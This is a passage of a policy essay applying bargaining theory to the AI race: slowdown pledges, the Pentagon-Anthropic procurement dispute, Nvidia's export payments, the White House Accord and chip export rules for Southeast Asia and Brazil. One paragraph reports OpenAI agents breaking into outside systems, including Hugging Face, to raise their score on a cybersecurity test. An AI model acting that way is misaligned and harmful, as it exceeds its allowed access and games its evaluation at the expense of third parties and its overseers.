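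Kaplan's case for the change depends on how the dangers from different firms combine. In the three-firm example, a firm that holds back alone gets 4 instead of 18, so it has good reason not to, but its restraint still lowers the danger to each firm from 12 to 8. The danger falls because each additional racing firm adds to it. If one reckless firm were enough to cause the whole disaster, as Tan's model assumes, restraint by a single firm would achieve nothing.

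### From the employees' letter to the September essay

In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". One signer, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. The petition did not bind any company, but employees have some leverage because the companies compete to hire them.

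Amodei claims that this competition already spreads good practice. In a later essay, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. Such pressure needs no agreement between competitors, so it avoids the antitrust problem. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this pressure a "cool dynamic" but suspects that some candidates praise a safety practice to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which could mislead the other companies.

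In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, without waiting for anyone else, to giving outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee. They would check whether the company kept its safety promises and would report incidents. He did not offer to have Anthropic accept a lasting speed limit alone. He wrote that limits on the pace of progress would require coordination among companies in democratic countries, and he called some of this coordination "legally challenging" without government help.

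Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. This was a real success for a pledge made without conditions, though it asked for fairly little. A company that admits evaluators gives up some secrecy and staff time, which is much less than the market it could lose by slowing down. Evaluators are mainly valuable because they could show rivals whether a company was keeping a later promise to slow down, which no company can do convincingly for itself.

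The heads of xAI and Google DeepMind also endorsed the essay. Meta's position was different. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that its head, Mark Zuckerberg, had called in August for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Meta has enough money to keep racing if others slow down, so it could be firm C. But it does not reject every safety measure. Zuckerberg later signed and praised a White House accord on safety controls, and Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, has said that people must never hand society over to AI.

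By the end of November both companies had let evaluators in, but thezvi reports that neither was giving them the full access it had promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Even partial access let the public learn that Anthropic was speeding up while its chief executive called for everyone to slow down. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

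### Pauses after incidents and pauses that depend on rivals

Some pauses show little about whether companies would hold back for one another's sake. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, working on a cybersecurity test, broke into outside systems to get a higher score. One target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. Even without competitors, a company in that position would have reasons to stop, such as repairing its security and avoiding lawsuits.

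On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and its methods for aligning a model's behaviour with human intentions. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said that no specific incident had caused the delay. He did not make it conditional on rivals' actions.

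| Pledge or pause | What triggers it | Does it depend on rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | A suitable project is close to AGI | Yes, on their progress |
| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | Unsafe models, if Anthropic has a substantial lead | Yes, on how far behind they are |
| OpenAI's training pause, July 2026 | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | No |
| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | None | No for Anthropic; OpenAI followed |
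| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | Its own wish for higher safety standards | No |

The November delay is the best evidence so far that a leading company will give up some speed without a promise from its rivals, but it is still weak. Outsiders cannot check the original schedule, and Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its 26 October filing for a public share sale. A false statement there could bring legal penalties, so Anthropic probably did postpone something. But it decided to do so before the essay, and it alone decides when the delay ends.

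The harm to Anthropic is also uncertain. Smaller research projects continued during the delay. If they kept progress at half its usual rate, a six-week delay would set Anthropic back three weeks against its rivals. The share price rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, but this is poor evidence of what investors thought of the delay, because index funds had to buy the shares that day for an unrelated reason.

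The companies have talked about slowing the training of future models, but they have kept competing as before to sell their current ones. Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, and thezvi's *AI #196* mentions new releases from OpenAI later that month.

Amodei now wants Congress to impose limits on every leading company. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor, with some exceptions for safety work. Anthropic has started its own 14-day version as an experiment. A law would bind reluctant American firms but not Chinese ones. Amodei estimates that American models lead Chinese models by 6 to 12 months at most. Two 90-day waits a year would use up six months of that lead if each delayed development by the full 90 days, though the real loss would be smaller because developers could keep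 working with their older models.

OpenAI replied within hours. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence and raising the limit as safety methods improved. Before moving to the next level, a company would have to show that it had adequate protection against that level's risks. OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity in different ways. UA.News adds that OpenAI did not explain what role the government would play or what would happen to a company that broke the limit. The proposal therefore lacks the common measure and the penalty that a conditional pledge needs.

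### What companies and governments can threaten

President Trump rejected the call for a slowdown in September, so the companies would have to persuade or pressure their own government to get the law they want. The companies and the government each have several threats they could make.

| Threat | Means or example | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Government stops buying | A ban on a supplier's products in defence work | The government needs another supplier |
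| Government refuses a licence | Exports of advanced chips | It also loses revenue and influence abroad |
| Government investigates | An antitrust inquiry into a joint slowdown | It takes time, and courts may disagree |
| Government compels | The Defense Production Act of 1950, under which it can demand priority for its orders | Unwilling staff may resign |
| Company withdraws | A suspended investment or product | The company loses the market too |
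| Company relocates | Research or data centres moved abroad | Staff, chips and power supplies are hard to move |
| Company sues | A challenge to a ban | It may lose, and the ban may apply in the meantime |

OpenAI's data-centre project in Britain shows how hard it can be to recognise a threat. OpenAI launched the project in September 2025 and later put it on hold, reportedly because of high energy costs and unfavourable regulation. It said it would resume when conditions supported long-term investment. The pause could be pressure on the British government, an ordinary business decision, or both. If the project would have lost money, stopping it cost OpenAI nothing, so a threat to stay away would be credible. OpenAI kept its large research centre in London, so it was not threatening to leave the country altogether.

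### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The most serious public dispute between a government and an AI company has been over the terms on which the US military may use Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted contractors to accept "all lawful uses". In February 2026 the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the Defense Department began to remove Claude from its systems. Contractors also had to stop using Claude in their work for the department.

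The department could do this because it had other suppliers. Patell and Guest mention recent military awards, with a ceiling of $200 million, to Google, OpenAI and xAI as well as Anthropic. The other suppliers improved what the department would get without a deal. They also meant that Anthropic's refusal might change whose model the military used without changing what the military did with it. A joint refusal by all four would have been much stronger, but competitors who agree not to supply a customer run a serious risk of breaking antitrust law.

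Anthropic could also afford to refuse, because the award was small for a company that raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November. It was probably more worried that contractors might find it simpler to drop Claude altogether, and that its reputation would suffer.

Anthropic went to court twice, because the government had used two different laws. The results conflict:

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
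|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| What counts as a risk | Mainly hostile or malicious acts | Acts by any person who could deny, disrupt or manipulate a system |
| Result | Designation unlawful (August) | Exclusion upheld, 2 to 1 (25 September) |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Schelling's account of reputation implies that the Pentagon had a motive to make an example of a critic because it deals with many suppliers.

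The judges in Washington took a different view of the case before them, accepting that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but holding that the law depends on what a supplier does, not on its reasons. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to prevent some national security tasks. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary that favours the ruling, adds that Claude had already refused some government requests involving threat assessments and classified documents.

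The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, objected that honest and open enforcement of restrictions is not the kind of risk Congress had in mind. Building a limit into a model makes a company's safety promise more believable, because its sales staff cannot waive the limit for an important customer. But on the majority's reading, a built-in limit can also justify a ban. A company that sells to the military therefore has a reason to keep its safety limits vague or easy to remove.

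The government carried out its threat and Anthropic kept its limits, so neither got the agreement it wanted. The ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government, and the California decision was still in force at the end of September. Anthropic signed a safety accord with the same administration four days after it lost in Washington.

### Nvidia's payments to the government

Nvidia and the US government, by contrast, reached a deal. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence to export the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier export controls. That August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China, in return for licences. In December President Trump set the share at 25 percent for the more powerful H200.

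The government would have had difficulty suing for the payment under the first agreement. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and Nvidia told investors in August 2025 that the government had published no regulation requiring the payment. But the government could have refused the next licence, and that threat can enforce such an agreement as long as Nvidia keeps needing licences. In January 2026 the administration gave the payment a firmer legal basis by imposing a 25 percent tariff on such chips passing through the United States on their way abroad.

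Suppose a chip sells for 100 and costs 40 to make, and neither Nvidia nor the government gets anything from it without a licence. If the government saw no security harm in the sale, the Nash solution would divide the profit of 60 equally, so a government share of 15 or 25 percent of the sale price leaves Nvidia with more than half the profit. If the government believed that each sale did 20 worth of harm to national security, it would lose 5 by accepting 15. It would need 20 to break even, and the Nash solution would give it 40.

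If the government was acting consistently in August 2025, it either put the harm from each sale below 15 percent of the price or expected some other benefit, such as better relations with China. Critics can fairly object that a payment does not make a dangerous chip safer. The Treasury gets the money, while any harm would fall on the public and on allied countries, which received nothing. A government that earns money from each sale may also judge the next licence application less strictly.

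The two American parties had bargained over how to divide the proceeds of chip sales that also needed China's consent. China bought so few of the chips that the division mattered little.

### Companies as brokers of the race

Companies can also gain leverage by influencing what a government fears. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of US congressional hearings in 2023 and 2024, finds that industry representatives often appealed to hostility between countries. They linked the freedom to develop AI with American values, and several senators then adopted the argument.

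Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu and colleagues (2026) call technology actors "power brokers" in the title of their paper on the American-Chinese race. The term suits companies that deal with both sides of a rivalry or explain one side to the other. The advice these companies give tends to match their business interests. Huang and Amodei, for example, hold opposing views on chip sales to China. Huang also rejects the call for a slowdown, which would reduce Nvidia's orders. Zuckerberg calls for faster American innovation, which would help Meta.

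These people may still believe what they say, and some of them may be right. Amodei's position has also lost him support in Washington, where David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to shape regulation in its own favour. But a government that hears about the race mainly from companies with something to sell will find it hard to judge how large the American lead is or how much of it the country would lose by being cautious. Han and colleagues add that belief in a race can start one, even if there was none before. If a company persuades its government that China is racing, the government's response gives China a reason to race.

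### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four main promises. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and make sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will also assess them. An independent committee of the board will oversee this work and make sure the company fixes any problems.

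The accord solves part of the three-firm problem. Meta and xAI signed along with the companies that had called for caution, so no signatory has to fear that another leading American developer has openly refused the same controls. The accord achieved this by leaving out the difficult subject of limits on how fast a company may develop AI or how capable a model may become, so a company can keep all four promises while racing.

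Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal duties, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It also lacks a common auditor and an agreed method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor, and its rivals would have no agreed standard on which to base an objection. In terms of the repeated game, the accord neither makes cheating easy to detect nor sets a penalty for it.

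The accord could still have some effect. The signatures were public, so a company whose model later caused harm would have to explain why its controls had failed. Board members who ignore an auditor's written warning take a personal risk. Although the accord is voluntary, a company could face legal action for falsely telling customers or investors that it had independent audits. These penalties depend more on what a company claims about its controls than on how well they work.

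The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. A president's signature makes such meetings politically easier, but it does not change antitrust law, and a later administration could take a different view of them. Discussing testing standards is probably legally safe, but a joint decision to delay the next generation of models would need a clearer legal basis, such as a law or formal clearance from antitrust authorities.

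The signatories acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Until that happens, the best evidence that the accord binds anyone would be a company delaying a profitable release because its outside auditor objected.

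## Third countries and others outside the bargain

The leader and the laggard in the earlier examples deal only with each other. Real AI powers also depend on other countries for chips, machinery, electricity and data-centre sites, and a third party with something both sides need can demand a share of the gains. The risks these powers accept affect everyone, so a third party may bear part of them even if it has nothing either side needs.

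### What an essential supplier is worth

A coalition is a group of parties that act together, and its value is the most they can gain without anyone else. Suppose a leader and its rival both need an input that only one supplier sells. The leader and the supplier can gain 60, the rival and the supplier can gain 40, and all three can gain 100. Every other group gains 0, including the leader and the rival together.

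The Shapley value is one way to divide the 100. Each party receives the average amount it would add on joining, taken over every order in which the parties could join one at a time.

| Order of joining | Leader adds | Rival adds | Supplier adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, rival, supplier | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Leader, supplier, rival | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Rival, leader, supplier | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Rival, supplier, leader | 60 | 0 | 40 |
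| Supplier, leader, rival | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Supplier, rival, leader | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| **Average** | **30** | **20** | **50** |

In effect, the supplier makes two separate deals and takes half of each. If it could serve only one customer, the three could make at most 60 together, and the supplier's Shapley value would be about 37, or 61 percent of the total. A third party can therefore profit from the rivalry between the other two.

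The Shapley value gives a party credit for every coalition it might join, including those that will never form. Ray and Vohra treat what a coalition could get by leaving as a minimum, not as a disagreement point. With disagreement payoffs of 0, their solution gives each party a third of the 100. The leader and the supplier then have about 67 between them, more than the 60 they could make by leaving. The rival and the supplier also have more than the 40 they could make by leaving. Neither threat to leave changes the division, so the supplier gets 33 instead of the 50 it gets under the Shapley value.

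If the leader and the supplier could make 80 without the rival, and could threaten to divide it however they liked, they would no longer accept an equal three-way split. They would get 40 each and the rival would get 20. On this view, a supplier's power depends on whether it would really do better by leaving with one of its customers.

### Why suppliers do not get half

Two companies closely resemble the supplier in the example. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Both are very profitable, but neither they nor their governments can dictate terms to Washington.

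One reason is that an AI developer needs several such companies. If three suppliers were all indispensable, they and each customer would split the gains from serving that customer equally four ways, and each supplier would get 25 in total instead of 50. Suppliers that can replace one another would get even less, about 17 each if there were two and each could serve both customers.

Suppliers also face threats. When the United States restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, Mondaq's legal commentary *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022) judged that the controls' long-term effect would depend greatly on whether the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan adopted similar ones. This gave those governments something to bargain with. Washington weakened their position by claiming authority over their companies' products.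 Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that rules issued in December 2024 cover foreign-made chipmaking equipment that contains any chip of American origin, and presume that all foreign-made chipmaking equipment contains one. Washington exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which already had similar controls, so a threat of this kind can work without being carried out.

Suppose the supplier in the example needs the leader's permission to sell to the rival. The supplier and the rival can then make nothing without the leader, and the Shapley values change:

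| | Leader | Rival | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier free to sell to both | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Leader can veto sales to the rival | 43.3 | 13.3 | 43.3 |
| Leader uses the veto | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The leader gains 13.3 from its veto if it allows the sale and takes a share of the proceeds, as Washington did with Nvidia's chips. If it blocks the sale, it earns no more than it did without a veto, and the supplier loses 20. A leader that blocks sales must therefore expect some other benefit, such as a weaker rival, and the supplier bears much of the cost.

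A supplier's government may also need the leader for something more important than chip sales. Taiwan buys most of its weapons from the United States, so it would be reluctant to withhold chips in a dispute over AI, even if doing so would greatly harm the United States.

### Deals that leave outsiders the risk

Two AI powers can reach an agreement that is good for both of them and bad for the world. Suppose they can choose a cautious plan worth 90 to them together or a faster one worth 100. The faster plan adds a 2 percent chance of a disaster in which each of them would lose 100 and the rest of the world would lose 2,000. The expected loss is 4 for the two powers together and 40 for everyone else. The two powers gain a net 6 from the faster plan, so the Nash solution would select it, although the world as a whole loses 34.

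Outsiders could pay the two powers to be careful. Any payment between 6 and 40 would leave everyone better off. But if 100 countries share the outside loss equally, each loses only 0.4, so more than 15 of them would have to contribute, and each would prefer that others pay. Offering to pay also gives the powers a reason to exaggerate how much they want the faster plan.

### The November 2026 chip rule

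Outsiders can also be harmed when one power tries to restrain the other, though countries in Southeast Asia at first gained from American chip controls. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips after China lost access to them, because Chinese companies could apparently still rent computing power abroad.

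The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, forecast that remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. It also expected about 75 percent of China's overseas AI computing to be in Southeast Asia, according to The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule*. If both forecasts are right, the region would provide almost a fifth of China's AI computing. The business is also important to the hosts, though how much they depend on it is uncertain. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) puts the China-linked share of Southeast Asian data-centre capacity at 32 to 63 percent.

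These countries resemble a supplier that needs the leader's permission, because they have little to rent out without American chips. The November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. It exempts recipients with headquarters or a parent company in the United States, as long as the exporter reports the transactions (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Amazon, Microsoft and Google can therefore equip data centres in these countries without a licence, while a local competitor has to apply and wait.

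The rule pressures governments as well as companies. According to Correio Braziliense's *EUA impõem restrições à exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026), a country that tolerates evasion could face import restrictions, controls on other kinds of chips and a lower status in the American export system. National Law Review reports that the Commerce Department also claims that renting advanced chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. That claim could expose data-centre operators to penalties for business they thought was lawful.

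According to Holland & Knight, the rule also requires licences for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved entities, and chip designers based in Israel cannot get the "authorized" status open to designers in Taiwan and many allied countries.

### How the five countries responded

None of the five is known to have retaliated. Singapore offered to help Washington check how companies in Singapore use their chips. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said most chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue, but companies used only 1 percent of the chips there, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Losing some of the resale trade would therefore hurt Singapore less than losing chips for local use, and it is seeking "trusted access" for its own companies.

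Malaysia also chose to comply. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said anyone who wants American chips must follow American rules, and that the government would inform all 117 approved data-centre projects once it had official details (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*). The bank CIMB estimated the restrictions would lower Malaysia's 2027 growth by 0.19 percentage points in the worst case. Defiance could cost much more, because data-centre and cloud projects made up over a third of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026 (The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*).

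On 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia would accept that American companies may export the chips they make there only to the United States, but would not stop Chinese or other companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026)). The November rule does not require Malaysia to exclude such investors, so Malaysia has lost nothing by refusing so far. The refusal is useful as a public commitment made before Washington demands more.

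Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, promised to act against data centres that re-export chips and said Thailand would have to talk to Washington to keep supplies coming. She warned that new projects without American approval might never be finished. The Thaiger mentions no response from Indonesia, but it reports that Nvidia paused server shipments to all four Southeast Asian countries while it worked out how to comply, so customers lost supplies before Washington had ruled on their licences.

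Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026) reports that the United States listed Brazil under its rule restricting chip sales because the country's data-centre industry was growing fast and Huawei ran cloud services there, but did not accuse Brazil of deliberately passing chips to China. Brazil's government formed a task force under two ministers and stressed that the rule was not a ban. The country's software industry association complained that exempting American companies made competition unequal. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, points out that the rule may also affect a supercomputer the federal government plans to buy, even though that is a public project.

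Brazilian officials did not rule out contesting the rule, but they acknowledged that American control of the chip supply gives Washington great influence (Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips*). Washington has also licensed sales to China itself, approving nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, though China bought few of them (HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*). China can threaten American industry with a mineral embargo, and none of the five nations under the new license rules has a threat of similar force.

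### Proposals to share the gains

Several proposals would give outsiders part of the gains from AI. The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, is a promise by an AI company to donate a share of its profits if they become extremely large. The company makes the promise before anyone knows whether it will succeed, which keeps the expected cost low. For example, a hypothetical company with a one in a thousand chance of making $1 trillion would lose only $200 million on average by promising to donate 20 percent of it.

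Keeping the promise would cost that company $200 billion. A court could enforce the contract, but a company with that much money could move its profits elsewhere or lobby its government to change the law. The clause would also give other countries no say in how carefully the company built AI, even though they would receive money if it succeeded.

O'Keefe's later proposal, "Chips for Peace", would require countries to accept rules in return for shared benefits. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the United States could use benefit-sharing to win agreements, describes it as a coalition, probably led by the United States, whose members would regulate AI at home and agree not to spread dangerous capabilities. Members would share benefits to compensate one another for the burden of regulation, and a member that broke the rules could lose those benefits. If the leading members stopped sharing,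 the others could stop cooperating, but this threat works only while the leaders still need their cooperation.

The essay distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly unchanged, from power-sharing, which makes the recipient significantly stronger relative to the provider. Money, medical technology and monitored use of an AI model are usually benefits. Unmonitored use of the best models, or a real say in how their owner uses them, would be power. The two categories overlap, because a large enough payment also makes a country more powerful if nobody can take it back.

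| Proposal | Who pays | What recipients give up | What might keep the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | A company with enormous profits | Nothing | A contract that courts can enforce |
| Chips for Peace | Mainly the coalition's leading members | The freedom to leave AI unregulated or spread dangerous capabilities | The leaders' need for continued cooperation |
| Benefit-sharing | The leading government | For example, lax controls on weaponised AI | A good record, treaties, or assets held by a third party |
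| Power-sharing | The leading government, in influence as well as money | Possibly a national AI programme | The recipient's own greater power |

The provider wants to be able to withdraw what it shares, as it can with remote access to a model, but the risk of withdrawal makes its promise of access less valuable to recipients. Suppose a country would have to give up an AI programme worth 20 in return for access worth 5 a year. It needs to expect at least four years of access to accept. If it sees a one in three chance each year that access will end after that year, it can expect only three years, worth 15, and should refuse.

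*Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests moving in small steps that each side can reverse. For example, a country might halt its AI programme without dismantling it. The essay concedes that this and other ways of making promises credible may fail once the leader is dominant, which is the power shift problem that Patell and Guest describe. It argues that a state asked to give up its advanced AI programme may therefore insist on power-sharing. Power is harder to take back once it has been handed over, but sharing it is also riskier for the leader, as is sharing technology with a close rival.

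The essay also suggests offering Taiwan and other important suppliers money and protection in return for secure supplies and stricter export controls. That would compensate suppliers for part of what they lose by refusing to sell to the rival. A country that has neither an essential input nor a serious AI programme has little to trade, so any share of the gains it gets will depend mostly on generosity, even if it faces the same danger as everyone else.

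### What middle powers can do for themselves

Middle powers are countries with wealth or important industries but little prospect of leading in AI alone. One option for them is to bargain as a group. In the example with two interchangeable suppliers, the suppliers get about 33 in total if they bargain separately and 50 if they bargain together. At Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned that countries that negotiate one by one with a dominant power compete to be the most accommodating.

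The responses to the chip rule fit his description. Wong and Anwar were both in Manila for a summit of Southeast Asian leaders in November, but Anwar presented Malaysia's position to Trump, and Singapore opened its own talks on trusted access. A joint position would be hard to maintain. If two suppliers agreed to split their 50 into 25 each, the leader could offer one of them 30 to break away. That supplier would gain 5, and the leader and its rival would have 70 to divide instead of 50. Similarly, a host country that wins trusted status can attract the projects its neighbours lose.

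A third country can also use its control over an input. Brazil's software association points to the country's available energy, which data centres need in large quantities. But a developer can build elsewhere, so a host has the most leverage after a company has invested and before that company has alternatives. Using that leverage once would discourage the next investor. Turning to the other power is also risky, since Huawei's presence was one of the reasons Washington put Brazil on its list.

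Host countries may have more to gain by supplying information. Singapore says it knows exactly how data centres on its territory use their advanced chips. Malaysia plans to make data centres declare chips subject to American controls, though its trade ministry did not yet have details of their Chinese customers, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Any agreement to limit large training runs would need such records from third countries, because otherwise either side could cheat by renting computers abroad. Hosts could offer access to their records in exchange for chips or a say in the agreement. They would have to convince both powers that the records were accurate, and they might lose customers to countries that required less disclosure.

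Middle powers could also build AI together, which would give them something to fall back on if a leader cut them off. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", very large shared computing centres. Raising enough money would be one difficulty. Malaysia alone approved about $30 billion of data-centre and cloud projects in the first nine months of 2026, more than the whole European fund. Partners would also have to agree on where to put the computers and who could use them.

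A joint project that bought American chips would still depend on Washington's permission. One that built advanced AI would add another competitor to the race, and in most of the race models more competitors mean more danger. The partners could reduce that danger by focusing on safety research or on AI for particular uses such as medicine, but that would give them less to bargain with.
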